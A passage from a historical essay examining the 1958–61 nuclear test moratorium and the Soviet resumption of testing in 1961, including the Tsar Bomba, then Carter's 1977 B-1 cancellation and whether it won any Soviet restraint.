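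Each side also had reasons for its position that had little to do with earthquakes. Eisenhower valued inspection partly because it would put qualified observers inside the Soviet Union, a closed country. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He saw secrecy as part of Soviet defence, so he considered even an inspector who looked only for bomb tests a danger.

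### 1960 and the U-2

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban all tests except underground ones below about 20 kilotons, the smallest size it thought a control system could adequately monitor. The Soviet Union accepted in March, provided that the smaller tests also stopped while scientists from both sides studied how to detect them. Eisenhower overruled the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission and agreed to a one-year pause. The leaders planned to settle the length of the pause and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May.

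France exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. It had refused to give up its programme unless the other nuclear powers stopped enlarging their stockpiles and began to cut them. The Soviet Union had promised in August 1959 not to test unless the "Western Powers" resumed testing. France was a Western power but had never tested before, so it was debatable whether its test counted as a resumption. The Soviet Union did not resume testing at that point.

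On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed. The talks continued in a much worse atmosphere. In the spring of 1961 the new Kennedy administration offered to accept as few as 12 inspections a year and to cut the number of control posts in the Soviet Union from 22 to 19. By July the State Department was complaining that it had received no constructive response.

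Without a treaty, nobody built the control posts, so each side had to rely on its own instruments. The *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, which circulated the Bethe panel's technical findings in 1958, estimated that the American network had at least a 90% chance of detecting an underground explosion of 10 kilotons or more but could not identify it as nuclear. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told Kennedy in April 1961 that detecting a small Soviet test would be a matter of luck. American instruments picked up hundreds of signals during the moratorium, some of which might have looked like secret tests. Jacobson and Stein report that the United States raised no questions about them for fear of upsetting the negotiations.

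### What the United States kept doing

Eisenhower said in a statement in December 1959 that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue. Some of it involved very small nuclear reactions. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes 35 such experiments at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the Livermore laboratory did a smaller number in Nevada.

A nuclear weapon contains ordinary explosive that squeezes uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction starts. In 1959 calculations suggested that if an accident set off this explosive at a single point, it might cause a nuclear explosion in several weapons already in service or about to enter it. To check whether these weapons were safe, Los Alamos scientists buried assemblies with too little nuclear material for a real nuclear explosion and set off the ordinary explosive, then repeated the test with slightly more material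 each time.

The first experiment took place on 12 January 1960. Eisenhower had approved the series on the understanding that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive, and his administration ruled that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". The largest release at Los Alamos was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound. Thorn and Westervelt say that such experiments could contribute almost nothing to new designs, though they maintained some testing skills.

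The ruling was reasonable given how small the releases were, but the United States had decided for itself what counted as a test, and for more than a decade few people outside Los Alamos knew about the experiments. The Soviet Union could have adopted its own definition just as quietly. The U.S. armed forces also stayed ready for full-scale tests. The 4950th Test Group's *Readiness Report, 1 April 1959* (1959) quotes orders to the Air Force to do nothing that would reduce its ability to test as soon as a moratorium ended.

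### How unilateral was it?

The Soviet testing halt of March to September 1958 came closest to being unilateral, although Khrushchev attached a condition that he had good reason to expect the West to break. The American suspension was conditional from the start. For about a week in November 1958, Eisenhower held off testing although he believed that the Soviet Union was still testing. After that, all three nuclear powers stopped testing, without a treaty or an agreed means of verification.

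It is harder to say whether the United States was matching the Soviet halt. Burr and Montford think that the halt put Washington under great political pressure. But the White House had already considered a suspension, and the United States stopped testing after its summer series, as White House scientists had advised. The Soviet halt probably hastened a decision that American officials already had reasons to make. The Soviet concessions in Geneva may have hastened it just as much, since Eisenhower made his offer the day after the experts finished.

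By 1960 the United States had promised only to give notice before it tested again, while the Soviet Union had promised not to resume testing before the West did. The Soviet promise was stronger, and it lasted until 1 September 1961.

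## Why did the Soviet Union resume nuclear testing in 1961?

On 21 June 1961 Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would test nuclear weapons again as soon as the United States did. On 10 July he called the country's leading weapons scientists to the Kremlin and announced that Soviet tests would resume that autumn.

The news surprised the scientists. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Big Ivan, The Tsar Bomba (“King of Bombs”)*, a history of the largest bomb in the series, Khrushchev opened the meeting by announcing his decision and allowed no discussion of whether the country needed more tests. His main reason was political. He thought the international situation was getting worse.

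Andrei Sakharov, the senior Soviet designer of hydrogen bombs, objected to resuming tests. He passed Khrushchev a note during the meeting, according to *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing* on sakharov.space, which draws on his memoirs. In the note, he warned that breaking the moratorium would give the United States an opportunity to improve its own weapons, and asked whether new tests would irreparably harm the test-ban talks and disarmament. Khrushchev answered at dinner, in front of everyone, for half an hour or more. He said that the Soviet Union could not allow itself fewer tests than the United States, that its opponents understood only strength, and that he would be a "jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Nobody else objected openly, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Sakharov obeyed and took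 charge of the biggest bomb.

Accounts differ on how long the preparations took. Kennedy later said they had gone on secretly for many months, while the Nuclear Weapon Archive dates the scientists' work on a test series from the July meeting, 53 days before the first explosion. Both may be right, because crews can get a test site ready before anyone orders the bombs. The U.S. Air Force had kept its own test forces ready throughout the moratorium. Soviet scientists had also spent the pause developing new designs.

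### What Khrushchev told the Americans

On 26 July 1961, Khrushchev met John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. According to the Soviet minutes, *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1961), Khrushchev said that his conscience was clear and that the Soviet Union was not testing in secret. He said his designers were pressing him to let them test, but he had held them off so far. He also said his scientists had suggested a 100-megaton bomb, equivalent to 100 million tons of TNT, and that he had told them the Americans might test first "and thereby help us".

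Khrushchev's claim that he was still resisting the scientists was false, because he had given them their orders sixteen days earlier. McCloy, who could not have known this, said that Kennedy was also under great pressure to test, and that the United States could not put up with the situation for long without some assurance that the Soviet Union was keeping its word.

The Soviet news agency Tass broadcast the decision to resume testing at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August. American intelligence had learned of it beforehand, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and the White House replied in about two hours. According to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), the Soviet statement accused the United States of being about to start underground tests and mentioned designs for bombs of up to 100 megatons. The White House (1961) called the Soviet argument about Berlin a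 pretext, complained that Moscow had been blocking the Geneva talks since March, and recalled the American negotiator. The first Soviet test was on 1 September.

### Why that summer?

West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and American, British and French troops had been there since the end of the war. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany, which he said would end the three powers' occupation rights and oblige them to negotiate access to the city with the East German government.

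Berlin played a major part in the decision, according to a secret American intelligence estimate of 7 September, the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). By its account, Moscow first tried milder shows of strength, including a display of aircraft, a halt to troop cuts and extra money for defence. The estimate concluded that when the West did not give way, the Soviet leaders decided, probably in late July, to resume nuclear tests.

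Khrushchev had decided to resume testing by 10 July, at least two weeks earlier than the date given. Kennedy's speech calling for more arms, which Khrushchev criticised to McCloy on 27 July, came after that decision, so the tests cannot have been a reply to that American build-up. The Berlin crisis still best explains the timing, because it was already under way in June and Khrushchev himself had chosen to force a confrontation. He seems to have planned the tests as part of it.

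The military need for tests had been growing for longer. The same estimate listed work on missile defences, which it rated the most urgent, along with lighter warheads, bigger ones, and designs that used less uranium and plutonium. The Soviet Union had hardly any ICBMs in service, while the United States had many times as many nuclear weapons, some of them close to Soviet borders. Khrushchev claimed in his memoirs that scientists and soldiers had pushed him into testing. Some surely did, but the most senior designer argued against it, and the others learned of the decision from Khrushchev. According to the estimate, new designs were also unlikely to enter service in time to matter in the next few months. The weapons laboratories' wishes therefore help explain why Khrushchev wanted tests at some point, but not why he wanted them that autumn.

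Khrushchev would probably have preferred the Americans to test first. The estimate suggests that in the spring Soviet leaders expected this and looked forward to testing freely while Washington took the blame. American officials saw the same danger. Analysts had warned in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* that most peoples would expect new American tests to lead to Soviet ones. India wrote in a memorandum of 28 July that any state that resumed testing would be "primarily responsible" for what followed. The moratorium lasted partly because neither government wanted to end it first. By July or August, Washington had still not decided to test, and Khrushchev could not count on it to do so before the Berlin crisis came to a head.

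Khrushchev gave other reasons to Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, who visited Moscow in early September. One was that France had kept testing while world opinion did nothing. But the Soviet Union had not resumed testing after France's first test, almost seventeen months before the Kremlin meeting. Khrushchev's better point was that a treaty between the existing nuclear powers would not stop France or anyone else from building bombs in the future. McCloy had answered this in July by saying that a treaty was possibly the best way to put pressure on France.

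Khrushchev also told Nehru that the Soviet Union had carried out fewer tests than the Western powers and had a moral right to catch up. He had said much the same to Sakharov in July, so he probably believed it. But the gap had existed since 1958, so it cannot explain why the Soviet Union waited until 1961.

Khrushchev also objected to inspection as a cover for espionage. This might explain why there was no comprehensive treaty, but not why he resumed testing. In July McCloy had raised the idea of a gentlemen's agreement to stop tests in the atmosphere and under water, which both sides could detect without a full network of posts and inspectors. In September Kennedy and the British formally offered to end all tests that produced fallout, and kept the offer open until the 9th, according to a chronology in the ICAAD archive. Khrushchev turned it down that day, insisting on a German peace treaty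 and complete disarmament first, according to the news digest *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. If inspectors had been his main concern, he could have accepted.

### Twenty megatons, fifty or fifty-eight?

Nehru asked Khrushchev on 7 September whether exploding a 100-megaton bomb would make the air dangerously radioactive (*Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India*, 1961, Wilson Center Digital Archive). Khrushchev replied that the largest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons. He said it would test the device needed to set off a 100-megaton bomb, which the Soviet Union would build but not explode. He added that nobody could test even a 20-megaton bomb from an aeroplane, because the plane would not have time to get away.

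On 30 October a Soviet bomber dropped a 50-megaton bomb over Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. A huge parachute slowed its fall, and the plane was about 45 kilometres away when the bomb exploded.

Khrushchev almost certainly knew in September that he was misleading Nehru. Sakharov had settled on a 50-megaton version by mid-August, and he recalled that Khrushchev already knew about the plan for a record explosion when they met to review the programme that month. Khrushchev announced the real figure to a Communist Party congress on 17 October. Ten days later the United Nations appealed to him not to carry out the test.

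The bomb was designed to yield up to 100 megatons. Sakharov halved the yield by replacing uranium in the bomb with lead, which also removed most of the fallout. About 97% of the energy then came from fusion, which produces much less radioactive debris than fission.

In a speech the following March, Kennedy gave the yield as 58 megatons. A converted American tanker aircraft had flown so close to the explosion that the heat scorched its fuselage, and a panel led by Hans Bethe used the measurements to estimate 57 megatons. Soviet officials used that figure for thirty years, and Khrushchev repeated it in his memoirs. Russian sources since 1991 have given 50, including the official list of tests and the bomb's own designers. Nuclear Weapon Archive concludes that the American estimate was too high and that the Soviet government had no reason to correct an error in its favor. Fifty megatons is therefore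 the better figure, and Kennedy's was about 16% too high.

### What the tests gained and cost

The Soviet Union exploded more than 40 bombs in two months. Its largest earlier test had been 2.9 megatons. The new series included the giant bomb, another of 12.5 megatons, and others of less than a kiloton.

Kennedy described the results in a speech on 2 March 1962 (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). More than half of the tests were for developing new weapons, especially powerful ones light enough for existing missiles. Fourteen tests were of about a megaton or more, bringing the Soviet total of that size to 30. The United States had carried out 20 before the moratorium, so the Soviet Union went from four behind in large tests to ten ahead in a single autumn. It also used some high-altitude explosions, one more than 100 miles up, to measure effects on radar and communications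 that mattered for missile defence.

Kennedy was justifying American tests, so he had a motive to exaggerate the Soviet gains. Yet he conceded that the Soviet tests had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority and did not show that it had a working missile defence. He thought the main benefit was data that Soviet laboratories could study for two or three years before testing again.

The biggest bomb added the least to Soviet military power. No Soviet missile could lift it, and the only bomber that could carry it probably could not reach an American city with such a heavy load. Two of its designers later wrote that it was never a weapon. Very large bombs are also inefficient. The distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the energy, so a bomb ten times as powerful reaches only about 2.2 times as far and covers about 4.6 times the area, while ten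 of the smaller bombs would cover ten times the area.

In 1958, Sakharov published an estimate that each megaton of even a "clean" bomb would cause about 6,600 deaths worldwide over 8,000 years, through the radioactive carbon it produced. At that rate, the explosion of 30 October would eventually kill about 330,000 people.

The damage to the Soviet Union's reputation is harder to measure. Nehru warned Khrushchev on 6 September about the effect on world opinion, according to a summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, and in early November demonstrators marched near the Soviet embassy in New Delhi. But Moscow had limited the damage by announcing its decision to resume testing two days before leaders of neutral countries met in Belgrade. American analysts suspected that it wanted to speak before the conference could condemn new tests and hoped frightened neutrals would press the West to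 negotiate over Berlin. They thought the outcome of the conference, an appeal for Kennedy and Khrushchev to meet, tended to support this view.

### The United States resumes

Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to give neutral countries time to react. The day after the Soviet announcement, he recommended waiting a day or two and asking Nehru whether India still held to its July statement (Stevenson, 1961, *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)*). The White House also had little military reason to hurry, since it had just declared the American stockpile "wholly adequate".

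Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, while his offer to ban tests that produced fallout was still open. Two days later Khrushchev cited this order to Nehru as a reason for the Soviet tests, although those had started first. The American bombs ready for testing were so small that the White House worried about how they would look beside the Soviet ones. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, persuaded Kennedy not to rush into larger tests, and the White House later presented the lack of fallout as a virtue.

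Kennedy announced on 2 November 1961 that the United States was preparing to test in the atmosphere, and the tests, called Operation Dominic, began in April 1962. The series included more than 30 explosions over the Pacific, with a combined yield of about 40 megatons, less than that of the single bomb the Soviet Union tested in October 1961. Three of the tests were of a new kind of weapon that was expected to release far more energy for its weight. Wellerstein reports that American officials had meanwhile asked their laboratories what building a 100-megaton bomb would require, although they publicly called the Soviet bomb pointless.

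Sakharov had predicted that the Americans would use the end of the moratorium to improve their weapons, and they did. Khrushchev had expected it too, but the threat of American tests was not enough to stop him. Kennedy pointed out that in 1960 Khrushchev had said any country that broke the moratorium would force others to do the same.

### Was anyone testing in secret?

In July 1961 McCloy told Khrushchev that the United States had detected large explosions in the Soviet Union and could not tell whether they were nuclear. That summer a panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky investigated possible Soviet cheating, but the September estimate did not settle the question.

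American instruments could not reliably detect small underground nuclear tests. A March 1961 technical assessment, *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*, projected a 60 to 90% chance of detecting underground explosions of one or two kilotons in the Soviet Union and China, but only if three more years of research succeeded.

Later Soviet evidence suggests that Moscow was not testing secretly. According to the biographical site sakharov.space, neither the Soviet Union nor the United States nor Britain tested in 1959 or 1960. Khrushchev also complained to McCloy that untested inventions were piling up, which would make little sense if his designers had been trying them out underground. This evidence doesn't rule out a very small explosion, but it fits Scoville's prediction that Moscow would sooner quit the moratorium openly than cheat.

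### Did the Soviet Union exploit the pause?

Until the summer of 1961, the Soviet Union mostly matched American restraint. Both countries stopped test explosions but continued to build bombs and kept their designers at work. From 10 July, the Soviet Union exploited American restraint. Khrushchev was preparing a large test series while assuring an American envoy that he was holding his scientists back. If the site preparations began months earlier, the Soviet Union may have been hedging before July, but so was the United States.

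Both governments also had reasons to leave the moratorium. It tended to preserve an American technical lead, which the Soviet Union had good reason to resent. Kennedy was under pressure from his laboratories and armed forces to end it. The State Department's *August 1961*, a list of documents, shows that on 7 August he approved raising the limit on laboratory experiments from Eisenhower's equivalent of a pound of high explosive to one ton. The next day the White House asked for a standby plan to resume tests.

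Having a standby plan is still very different from deciding to test. Khrushchev also broke the Soviet promise not to test first, and he hid his decision for seven weeks. He could have declared in July that French tests or the Berlin crisis had released him from the promise, and then begun his preparations, which would have given the American laboratories those weeks to prepare as well.

### Kennedy's case against another moratorium

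Seaborg argued against another uncontrolled moratorium in October 1961, and Kennedy made the case in public the following March. Kennedy said that Soviet negotiators had kept the West talking in Geneva while their government prepared to test, and that a country that refrains from testing cannot match what its rival learns from a long series of tests. He warned that if the United States stopped again, the Soviet Union could study its new data, prepare in secret and resume testing in a way that might change the balance of power. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He still offered a treaty with verification, and said he would cancel the Pacific tests if the Soviet Union signed one before they began in late April.

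Kennedy also considered stopping tests while staying ready to resume them. He said that his administration had studied this option thoroughly and found it impossible. He argued that top scientists in a free society would not concentrate on an experiment that might never happen, and that large laboratories could not stay on standby indefinitely in case another country broke its word.

Some evidence supports this. According to a Los Alamos history in the ICAAD archive, the laboratory expected in the spring of 1961 to receive about two million dollars less than it thought it needed for weapons work, and the American laboratories assumed in their planning that the moratorium would last. After the Soviet announcement, the United States took almost eight months to begin testing in the atmosphere. Part of that delay was Kennedy's choice, since he did not announce preparations until November.

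The Soviet record suggests that "impossible" is too strong. Soviet laboratories had also gone almost three years without a test, yet they were ready 53 days after Khrushchev gave the order. They did have some advantages, consistent with Kennedy's argument. Their government could assign scientists to a project regardless of their views, as Sakharov's case shows, and it knew when the moratorium would end.

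The "uninspected" part of the argument is weaker. The West wanted inspectors to catch secret explosions, but the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing and then exploded its bombs in the atmosphere. The United States knew of the breach at once but could not conduct comparable tests for months, which gave the Soviet Union much the same advantage as if the breach had long gone undetected.

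A treaty would have made withdrawal more embarrassing and could have required notice. But Soviet scientists could have designed the bombs tested in 1961 without breaking a ban on explosions, even with every control post and inspection the West had asked for at Geneva.

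## Did cancelling the B-1 bomber win any Soviet restraint?

On 30 June 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would not put the B-1 bomber into production. He attached no conditions to the decision, as Khrushchev and Eisenhower had to their test halts, even though his diplomats were then negotiating limits on long-range weapons with Moscow.

### What the B-1 was for

The Air Force wanted 244 B-1s to replace its B-52s, the oldest of which had been flying for 21 years. The new bomber would enter Soviet airspace, jam the defenders' radar and attack targets deep inside the country. By 1977 the programme was about eleven years old, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980).

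President Nixon wanted the B-1 because American bombers made up for the Soviet lead in land-based missiles, not to answer a Soviet bomber. At a press conference included in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; One Step Forward*, he said that the Soviet Union, as far as he knew, had no new bomber force on the drawing board.

The Ford administration signed the first production contracts shortly before leaving office. In *Statement by Honorable Thomas C. Reed*, the secretary of the Air Force explained that the government could limit its liability month by month until June 1977, so Carter had until then to decide.

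### Why Carter chose the cruise missile

Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, took office leaning toward the B-1. He projected that by 1985, after a Soviet first strike, the Soviet Union's remaining weapons would be able to destroy more than twice as many targets as America's. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought Brown gave this projection too much weight. In *An Analysis of Your Upcoming Decision on Production of the B–1*, a secret June 1977 memo, he pointed out that the United States would have the advantage if it struck first, and that both sides had long had more weapons than worthwhile targets.

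Brzezinski agreed that better Soviet air defences would probably make the B-52 much less effective by the mid to late 1980s. But the Air Force could keep the B-52 useful by arming it with cruise missiles, small pilotless jets that it could release at long range. Huisken's *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (1980) describes a missile that flew below 200 feet, navigated by comparing the ground beneath it with a stored map, and reflected about a thousandth as much radar energy as a B-52. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the energy a target reflects so, other things being equal, a radar that could detect a B-52 at 200 miles would detect the missile at about 36 miles.

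The missile was also much cheaper. Brzezinski put the cost of the B-1 programme at $25 billion, or about $100 million for each of 244 aircraft. Time's *Carter's Big Decision*, published that July, put the cost of modifying a B-52 at $700,000, excluding the missiles. A French general told the magazine that one B-1 cost as much as 200 cruise missiles.

Brzezinski suggested delaying B-1 production, but Carter stopped it. He still kept the test aircraft flying, and he sped up the air-launched cruise missile by three years so that the Air Force could fully deploy it by about 1983. According to The Michigan Daily's *Carter halts B-1 production* (1977), he gave three reasons at his news conference: he had faith in the cruise missile, the B-52 was still useful, and the B-1 was expensive.

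Carter denied that his campaign statements against the bomber had governed his decision. The State Department's *Preface* to its records of his defence policy nonetheless describes his early review of the B-1 as fulfilling a campaign promise to rein in military spending. In Responsible Statecraft's *When Carter killed the B-1 Bomber*, a former White House budget official stresses that the Air Force, whose budget was shrinking, cared more about two new fighters than the B-1 and did not lobby the White House hard to keep it. Air Force lobbyists even joined peace campaigners in urging House members to end production, but the vote to take back the money was still close, 202 to 199.

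### Did anyone ask for a Soviet return?

None of Carter's stated reasons concerned what the Soviet Union might do in return. In his memo, Brzezinski wrote that he expected the decision to have little effect on the arms talks, because Moscow seemed used to the idea that the United States would deploy either the B-1 or a long-range cruise missile. He was more worried that a delay might make a treaty harder to get through the Senate.

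In a second memo, *Some Additional Observations On The B–1 Production Decision*, Brzezinski warned that Congress and the public would be hard to persuade while the Soviet Union was building up its forces. He wrote that a budget official had suggested reassuring them by returning the B-1 to research, putting cruise missiles on older B-52s, and starting work on a new aircraft to carry more of the missiles. The administration was therefore considering a substitute before Carter cancelled the B-1, and the substitute was meant to reassure Americans.

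Brzezinski came closest to proposing a condition when he wrote that slower growth in the Soviet threat would weaken the case for the B-1. Carter could have told Moscow this and offered to hold off production as long as the Soviet Union limited particular weapons. Brzezinski mentioned slower growth only as something the United States might learn about by waiting.

Nothing in Carter's announcement or his advisers' memos suggests that he expected the Soviets to show restraint in return, although he was familiar with the idea of reciprocal restraint. While defending his arms negotiator, Paul Warnke, in remarks published by the American Presidency Project, he said that each country would sometimes have to take the initiative on nuclear weapons, but that the overall balance of mutual restraint was what counted. The State Department's *Index* to its papers on the Soviet Union lists two other documents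 on the cancellation, so the memos are not the whole record.

The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met Carter at the White House less than three months later. Neither man mentioned the B-1, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977). Gromyko went through the Soviet concessions in the arms talks and told Carter that the Americans could not "pocket" them and leave the other questions unresolved.

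### What the Soviet press made of it

Daniel Papp, a political scientist at the U.S. Army War College, studied the Soviet response through newspapers, journals and broadcasts. He found in *Soviet Attitudes Toward Carter's 1977 Strategic Weapons Decisions* (1978) that until the eve of Carter's news conference, Moscow expected him to approve production. Most observers in Washington also expected him to build at least some of the aircraft.

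Carter's surprise cancellation of the B-1 won him no credit in Moscow. Tass called the American plans militaristic and accused the United States of seriously complicating the arms talks. Soviet commentators argued that the cruise missile was a way around arms limits and that cancelling the B-1 mattered little by comparison. They quoted Carter's press secretary as saying that the B-1 was not bad but the cruise missile was better.

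They also called the cancellation of the $25 billion programme a victory for the American military-industrial complex. They argued that the money would now go to more contractors, for cruise missiles, improved versions of the smaller FB-111 bomber, and the neutron bomb. In their view, Carter would keep a campaign promise and get credit for renouncing a weapon, while the arms industry as a whole would lose nothing.

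This was cynical but partly right. Brzezinski had told Carter that a contract for a new missile-carrying aircraft might win support from states with large aerospace industries, and that an influential senator from Boeing's home state recognised that the company had a good chance of getting cruise missile work. The Soviet commentators were less accurate about the FB-111. In September the budget director recommended opposing a new version based on B-1 technology, and Carter agreed. The editors' notes to *Memorandum From the Director of the Office of Management and Budget (Lance)* quote Carter as saying that any such programme "should be kept at a minimum".

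Papp compared Soviet reactions to several American decisions that year and found that criticism was milder when the Soviet Union had a similar weapon or programme of its own.

| American decision in 1977 | Similar Soviet weapon or programme | Soviet criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Build ten more Minuteman III missiles | Yes | Restrained |
| Fit Minuteman III with a more powerful warhead | Yes | Restrained, though sharper |
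| Speed up the cruise missile | None in service | Strong |
| Develop the neutron bomb | None in service | Strong |
| Seek more money for the MX, a mobile missile | Yes, the SS-16 | Low-key |

The pattern suggests that Soviet propagandists avoided condemning what their own government was doing. But with only five decisions, it is hard to rule out the simpler explanation that the cruise missile and the neutron bomb worried Moscow more. Papp himself thought real security fears played a part.

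Papp also suggested that the new American weapons may have made Moscow more willing to compromise in negotiations. Soviet leaders could see that the United States was willing to improve its forces and able to blame them for it. The arms talks went better from September 1977, and in November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told the American ambassador that he was pleased with their progress. But Papp wrote before the talks ended, and he warned that the same weapons could set off further rounds of the arms race.

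Carter's later explanation of the improvement conflicts with Papp's. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jimmy Carter* (1987), he said that American pressure over human rights had been the main reason for the Soviet refusals in March, and that Moscow became more cooperative once it understood that he was not singling it out. Neither man credited the improvement to the bomber's cancellation.

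Papp acknowledged that published Soviet sources made it difficult to separate what officials believed from what they wanted others to believe. For example, in April 1977 the Soviet army newspaper said that the Soviet Union could have developed a cruise missile but had chosen not to. In 1979, American officials revealed that the Soviet Union was testing an air-launched cruise missile over distances of about 750 miles. Huisken inferred that Moscow had probably committed in 1975 or 1976 to developing new cruise missiles. If so, the newspaper's claim was false when it appeared.

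The press is a better guide to what worried Moscow most, because Gromyko raised the same concern in private. He told Carter that cruise missiles on heavy bombers were one of the two main obstacles to a treaty. He also said that if the United States could test ship- and land-launched cruise missiles from aircraft, it could then produce thousands of them "like pancakes".

### Why a substitute earned so little credit

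A rival deciding whether to reciprocate restraint has to consider everything the other side will be able to do afterwards. Brzezinski estimated that about 60 large aircraft armed with cruise missiles would carry as many nuclear weapons as 150 B-1s. Even without the B-1, Soviet planners would still have to defend the country against hundreds of low-flying weapons, each smaller and harder to detect than a bomber.

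The United States had given up the B-1 and put more effort into the cruise missile, which was also harder to verify. Satellites could fairly easily count large bombers on their airfields, but according to the editor's note to Huisken's study, outside observers could not reliably tell a cruise missile's range or warhead by looking at it or watching its test flights.

The swap also revealed little about American aims, because a state seeking an advantage might choose the cheaper and more effective weapon too. Carter tried to answer Soviet fears by telling Gromyko that cruise missiles were too slow and too easy to identify in flight for a first strike, which would make them mainly weapons of retaliation. But the same could be said of bombers, so replacing them with cruise missiles gave Moscow little extra reassurance.

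The Soviet press still went too far in dismissing the cancellation. Every option that Brown's staff preferred put cruise missiles on at least some B-52s, with or without the B-1, so Moscow would probably have faced both weapons if Carter had approved production of the bomber. Cancelling it spared Moscow the B-1 for several years, but the accelerated cruise missile programme made that benefit harder to see.

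The administration did not want Moscow to think it was giving up on bombers. Later in 1977, when Carter asked whether the country needed to develop two competing cruise missiles for the B-52, Brzezinski replied that cutting back might send the wrong signal to Congress and the Soviets (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*).

### What the Soviet Union then did

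The Soviet Union could have matched the cancellation most directly by cancelling a heavy bomber of its own, but American officials knew of none they could ask it to cancel. Henry Kissinger, Ford's secretary of state, had even predicted in 1974 that Moscow would probably give up long-range bombers altogether. In fact, Soviet designers had been working since 1967 on what became the Tu-160, a supersonic bomber with the same kind of swing wing as the American aircraft. North and Morrocco drew attention to the resemblance in *Soviet Blackjack Shares Aspects Of U.S. B-1B and XB-70*. Work on the Tu-160 continued after Carter's decision in 1977, and the bomber first flew in December 1981.

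They did know about the Backfire, a smaller bomber that entered service in late 1974. The Soviet Union maintained that it was a medium-range aircraft outside the scope of the talks. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), most recent American estimates of its range fell between 3,500 and 6,000 miles, and it could reach the United States on some flight plans, especially with refuelling. Croker's study traces the dispute over the bomber from the Vladivostok summit of 1974 to the Vienna summit of 1979, so the dispute was well under way when Carter cancelled the B-1.

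By September 1977, as Carter understood it, the Soviet Union was ready to promise not to increase the Backfire bomber's production rate. Carter put the rate at 30 a year, but Gromyko would not confirm it. In Vienna, Brezhnev pledged to build no more than 30 a year. This pledge was the closest the Soviet Union came to restraint on bombers after the cancellation, but it capped production at about the existing rate and resulted from a long negotiation over the Backfire itself.

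Soviet air defences also kept improving. A prototype of the MiG-31, an interceptor designed to find and shoot down low-flying targets, had first flown in 1975. Cancelling the B-1 gave the Soviet Union little reason to spend less on such aircraft, because it needed much the same defences against the cruise missile and the planes carrying it. Brzezinski had similarly told Carter that if Soviet radar planes and long-range fighters could intercept missile carriers before they launched, they could intercept B-1s just as well. Any cut in air defence spending that the cancellation allowed would be almost impossible to separate from the extra spending that the cruise missile required.

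One of the main Soviet concessions in the arms talks came in May 1977, before the cancellation, when Soviet negotiators agreed to lower the overall ceiling on each side's long-range missiles and bombers from 2,400 to 2,250. On 22 September, Gromyko offered to limit land-based missiles with multiple warheads to 820 if the United States accepted Soviet terms on air-launched cruise missiles. So the cruise missiles, which Carter had kept, helped to produce an offer. Carter had to make a concession too, and the next day he stopped pressing for cuts in the largest Soviet missiles and accepted that Moscow could keep 308 of them.

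Carter's choice of the cruise missile probably encouraged Soviet bomber production in one way. That September he proposed a combined ceiling of 1,320 on multiple-warhead missiles and bombers armed with cruise missiles, of which only 1,200 could be missiles. To use its full allowance, a country would therefore need 120 bombers with cruise missiles. Huisken concluded that these rules virtually assured that the Soviet Union would modernise its bombers and eventually arm them with cruise missiles.

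### Did Carter give away a bargaining chip?

Carter's critics thought he should have got something from Moscow in return for cancelling the B-1. Bob Dole, a Republican senator from Kansas, said on the day of the announcement that the decision signalled a weak negotiating position (*Dole Says Carter B-1 Decision Jeopardizes U.S. Security and SALT Position*, 1977). Air Force Magazine (1977) complained that Carter had left a gap in US strategic forces. The trade journal *Aviation Week & Space Technology* attacked him for not asking the Soviet Union for any concession.

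Carter's defenders could reply that the decision was about cost, and that keeping the bomber as a bargaining chip meant paying for it until the Soviets agreed to a trade. Brzezinski estimated that two more years of work would raise the number of aircraft built from three to between 15 and 20, and the workforce from about 35,000 to more than 50,000. By then, cancelling would have been much harder politically. A similar problem had already arisen with the cruise missile. It began partly as a bargaining chip, but Huisken found that American negotiators had less freedom to trade it away as American and allied enthusiasm for it grew.

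It is also doubtful that Moscow would have conceded much in exchange for the B-1's cancellation. Soviet leaders knew that Carter had called the bomber wasteful in his campaign, and they were far more worried about cruise missiles. But *Pravda* had warned in April that the B-1 could complicate the talks, so they might have conceded something.

The critics have a stronger case when they say that Carter should at least have asked for something in return. Brown's study found that waiting a year and then building four aircraft a month would cost less than building two a month from the start. Carter could therefore have suspended production for a year and offered to extend the suspension if the Soviet Union cut production of the Backfire. He would have lost little if Moscow had refused. Such conditions could work without a treaty in force. After the Senate put off ratifying SALT II in 1980, Carter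 said that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev said something similar, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

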